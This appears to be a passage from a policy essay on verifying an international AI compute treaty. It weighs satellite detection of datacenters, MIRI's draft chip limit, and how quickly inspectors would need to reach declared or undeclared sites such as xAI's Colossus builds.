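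Some designs are also harder to recognize. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though it expects this to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. According to the Federation, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued more broadly in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number and type of chips or how much electricity they use.

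Secrecy would probably slow a builder down somewhat, though. xAI's fast builds relied on several large suppliers, a public utility and crews working on many jobs at once. A secret project would have to vet all of them or do without them. A state may be able to build quickly or secretly, but doing both would be much harder, and none of the fast projects described so far tried to do both.

Epoch's argument is convincing for finished gigawatt campuses, since a state is unlikely to keep one secret for a year from rivals that are looking for it. But this doesn't make annual declarations sufficient. The first clusters at both Memphis sites needed far less than a gigawatt, and each could have done a large training run before growing further. The other governments would also have to wait for the deadline before they could call an unreported site a breach.

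MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at 16 H100e. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, that many chips need about 22 kilowatts, or as much as two racks of ordinary servers by Epoch AI's figures. Satellites will not find a site that small, so such a treaty depends almost entirely on tracking the chips.

### What could inspectors add?

Inspectors can go inside, count the chips, read any activity logs and ask who is using the machines. Epoch's two estimates of the computing capacity at Alibaba's Zhangbei campus differ by a factor of four, and an inspection could determine the actual figure in a day.

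The first visit to a fast site has to come soon after the report to be useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention's limit of a year would be far too long. Even with 14 days' notice of chip transfers, inspectors would have slightly less than 35 days before training began in a finished hall, and they took 35 days to reach Fordow.

At a site like Colossus 1, a notice that work has started would come earlier, but inspectors who went immediately would find an almost empty factory. It would make more sense to visit when the first racks arrive and again once installation is complete.

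Inspectors need to reach an undeclared site even faster, because the company can remove the evidence. xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in 61 days, or about 1,600 a day. If a company could remove them at the same rate, 11,000 would be gone after a week and 57,000 after 35 days. Inspectors might still find empty racks and power records, but they would have lost the best proof of the site's original size.

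Inspectors would also try to interrupt whatever the chips were doing. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a training run the size of Grok 4's would be about a quarter finished after 35 days, so an inspection could still stop it. A run that only had to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have done so on the first day.

A slow reporting schedule would do less harm if the agreement also allowed inspections when a violation is suspected, as Wasil and colleagues describe. But a state that hadn't yet broken any reporting rule would find it easier to refuse or delay an inspection. If its report were already overdue, the other parties could treat the refusal as a second breach.
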